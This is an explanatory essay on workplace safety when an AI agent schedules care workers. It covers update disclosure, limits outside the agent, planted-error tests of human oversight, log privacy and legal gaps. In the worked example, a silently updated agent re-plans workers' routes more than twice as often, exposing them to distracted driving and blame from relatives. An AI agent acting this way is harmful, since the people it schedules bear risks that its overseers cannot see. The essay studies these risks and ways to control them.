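Nine weeks after all 60 workers start using the system, the vendor switches to a new model on a Tuesday night and calls it a minor update. The agency doesn't notice the switch. By Friday of the following week, changes have risen to 1.9 per shift, above the trigger of 1.5, although every plan has stayed within the outside limits. The log shows that the agent now re-plans a worker's whole route whenever a visit overruns.

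The deputy manager can act without proving that anyone has become ill. That afternoon, she stops the agent from changing plans without the coordinator's approval, asks the vendor to restore the old model and tells the workers why. On Monday, she and the workers' safety representative talk to the eight workers whose plans had changed most often. Several had read new instructions while driving. Clients with dementia had become upset when an unfamiliar person arrived, and relatives had blamed the workers for delays.

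None of these hazards was in the original assessment. The agency changes the outside program so that it delivers new plans only when a worker checks out of a client's home, before she drives off. The coordinator must now approve any change after the second in a shift, and the office contacts relatives about delays. The agency then repeats the simulated shifts and tries the new model with ten volunteers for two weeks. Changes average 0.9 per shift, so the agency extends the new model to the other workers. The limit on changes raises the share of visits that start more than 15 minutes late from 6% to 8%, and the agency may need another care worker to bring it down.

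### What the developer, vendor and employer must tell each other

The relatives blamed care workers for a plan the workers had not made. Lee (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management for *From Tool to Agent*. Some were in a similar position, as they had to explain an AI system's decisions to other people but had little authority over those decisions.

Gardhouse and colleagues call the wider difficulty a "many-hands problem": several companies shape what an agent does, and none of them sees the whole risk. A sensible division would follow what each one controls:

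| Who | What it controls | What it should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's general behaviour and the release of new versions | Known failures, changes in behaviour and the date it will withdraw an old version |
| Vendor | The standard prompt, tools and default settings | All of these, its test results, and any change at least 30 days ahead |
| Deployer, here the care agency | The goal, staffing, outside limits and the decision to use the agent | To workers: what the agent decides, the limits and triggers, the vendor's name and who can stop it. To the vendor: anything that goes wrong |

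The care agency should keep the main duty, as with any management software, because a model developer cannot foresee every risk of connecting its model to particular tools in a particular workplace. The New South Wales minister Sophie Cotsis took the same view of businesses that delegate tasks to a harmful algorithm. Mondaq's *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from digital work systems* quotes her as saying that "managers are responsible for the human impact".

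But the agency can't assess a change it doesn't know about. Gardhouse and colleagues judge that the AI Act requires too little detail from model developers to support close oversight of agents. Makers of tools, such as the map service, often fall outside the Act's main categories. The agency's contract therefore has to include notice periods and the right to keep an old version for a while.

An employer can also become a "provider" under the AI Act. If the agency buys a general-purpose assistant for office work and turns it into a system that evaluates care workers, it may create a high-risk system. Under the amended Act, the agency would then take on the provider's duties. The original provider would have to share technical documents, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

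### Harm can be slower than the updates

Depression and heart disease can take years to develop, while an agent may change every two months. If three of the 60 workers become depressed in a year and the agency uses six versions of the model, that is an average of half a case per version, too few for any health record to show which version was safe.

Employers have to judge each version of an agent by the demands it places on workers. Missed breaks and changed plans show up within a week. They are reasonable substitutes for health outcomes, but they are unproven because most research on job strain predates AI agents. A yearly survey can track slower changes in health. Adams-Prassl proposes an annual impact assessment, which would suit that purpose but be too slow as the only check.

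The employer can also limit how often the agent changes by accepting new models only twice a year, apart from urgent security fixes. Safe Work Australia lists more frequent change caused by technology as a source of risk, so keeping the agent stable helps protect workers. The vendor may charge for supporting an old version.

### Oversight can become a signature

The European Parliament warns that human oversight must not be "merely a formalistic exercise". If a coordinator approves 198 of an agent's 200 proposals, the agent may be good or she may have stopped reading the proposals, and her approval rate doesn't show which.

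The agency can test whether the coordinator catches faulty plans by planting ten a month among the proposals, such as a shift without a break. The outside program keeps these plans from reaching workers. If the coordinator misses three, she needs fewer proposals or more time to read them. The agency should tell her about the test and should not count her mistakes against her.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study that classifies the risks of workplace agents, concludes that even an agent that only assists people can gradually erode their skills and oversight if they rely on it too much. The coordinator should therefore plan one day a month by hand, because the agency will need that skill whenever someone stops the agent.

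These checks reduce the savings that make agents attractive, as Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that saves money only when nobody checks it is unsuitable for managing people. But if the agent saves the coordinator 25 hours a week and the checks take six, the agency still saves 19 hours.

### The log is a form of surveillance

A complete record of instructions also shows where each care worker was supposed to be all day. A manager could search it for evidence against someone she wants to dismiss. Molina and colleagues describe the same danger with software that schedules breaks to prevent burnout, because managers may use its data to monitor performance. Between July and September, the UK Government's *Make Work Pay* (2026) consultation asked for views on workplace monitoring technologies.

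The agency can reduce the danger by recording what the agent did and as little as possible about the worker. It can store late journeys by route and replace names with codes that the deputy manager and the safety representative can unlock only together. A written agreement should forbid using the log to discipline workers. Some risk remains, since colleagues in a workforce of 60 can often guess who drives a particular route. But without the log, the agency would have had only scattered complaints as evidence that changes to workers' plans had more than doubled.

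### Does safety law need amending for agents?

Much of this procedure has a basis in existing duties, but the law is less specific:

| Step | Already law | Proposed by scholars or the European Parliament | Extra precaution in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassess after a change | EU employers must adjust measures as circumstances change; Australia's model laws require a review before a change likely to bring new risks | European Parliament: a safety assessment for every significant change; Adams-Prassl: fresh notice to workers when the risk changes | Weekly numerical triggers |
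| Consult workers | EU employers must consult on the health effects of new technology | European Parliament: also consult on updates that directly affect pay, evaluation, tasks or hours | Interviews after a trigger |
| Oversee and stop the system | AI Act duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | European Parliament: power to override any automated decision, and reviews at workers' request; Aloisi and De Stefano: a duty to suspend harmful systems | Limits outside the agent, planted errors, a saved plan |
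| Keep decisions about people human | The GDPR restricts significant decisions made by software alone | Adams-Prassl: no automated dismissal | No recommendations on discipline |

Cefaliello and colleagues want a separate EU law on algorithmic management, partly because they consider existing safety rules too weak on psychosocial risk. The Framework Directive doesn't say whether a new AI model counts as a change in circumstances, and it doesn't require vendors to announce one. An inspector would struggle to fault a care agency for missing an update that the vendor called minor. The most useful amendment would require vendors to announce model changes and employers to reassess the work before accepting them.

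The planned Quality Jobs Act could include that rule. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management and psychosocial hazards as separate subjects. If the final text puts them in separate chapters, an employer might have to explain the agent's decisions to workers without having to check their breaks.

The New South Wales amendment also covers AI agents, but its main provisions can start no sooner than a month after the regulator publishes its inspection guidelines, according to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*. Union officials with an entry permit can already inspect a system when they suspect a breach, but they have no right to the employer's help. Even with that help, an official who arrives in March can't examine the agent as it was when it sent instructions in January unless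 the employer has kept the old prompt, the model's version number and the log.
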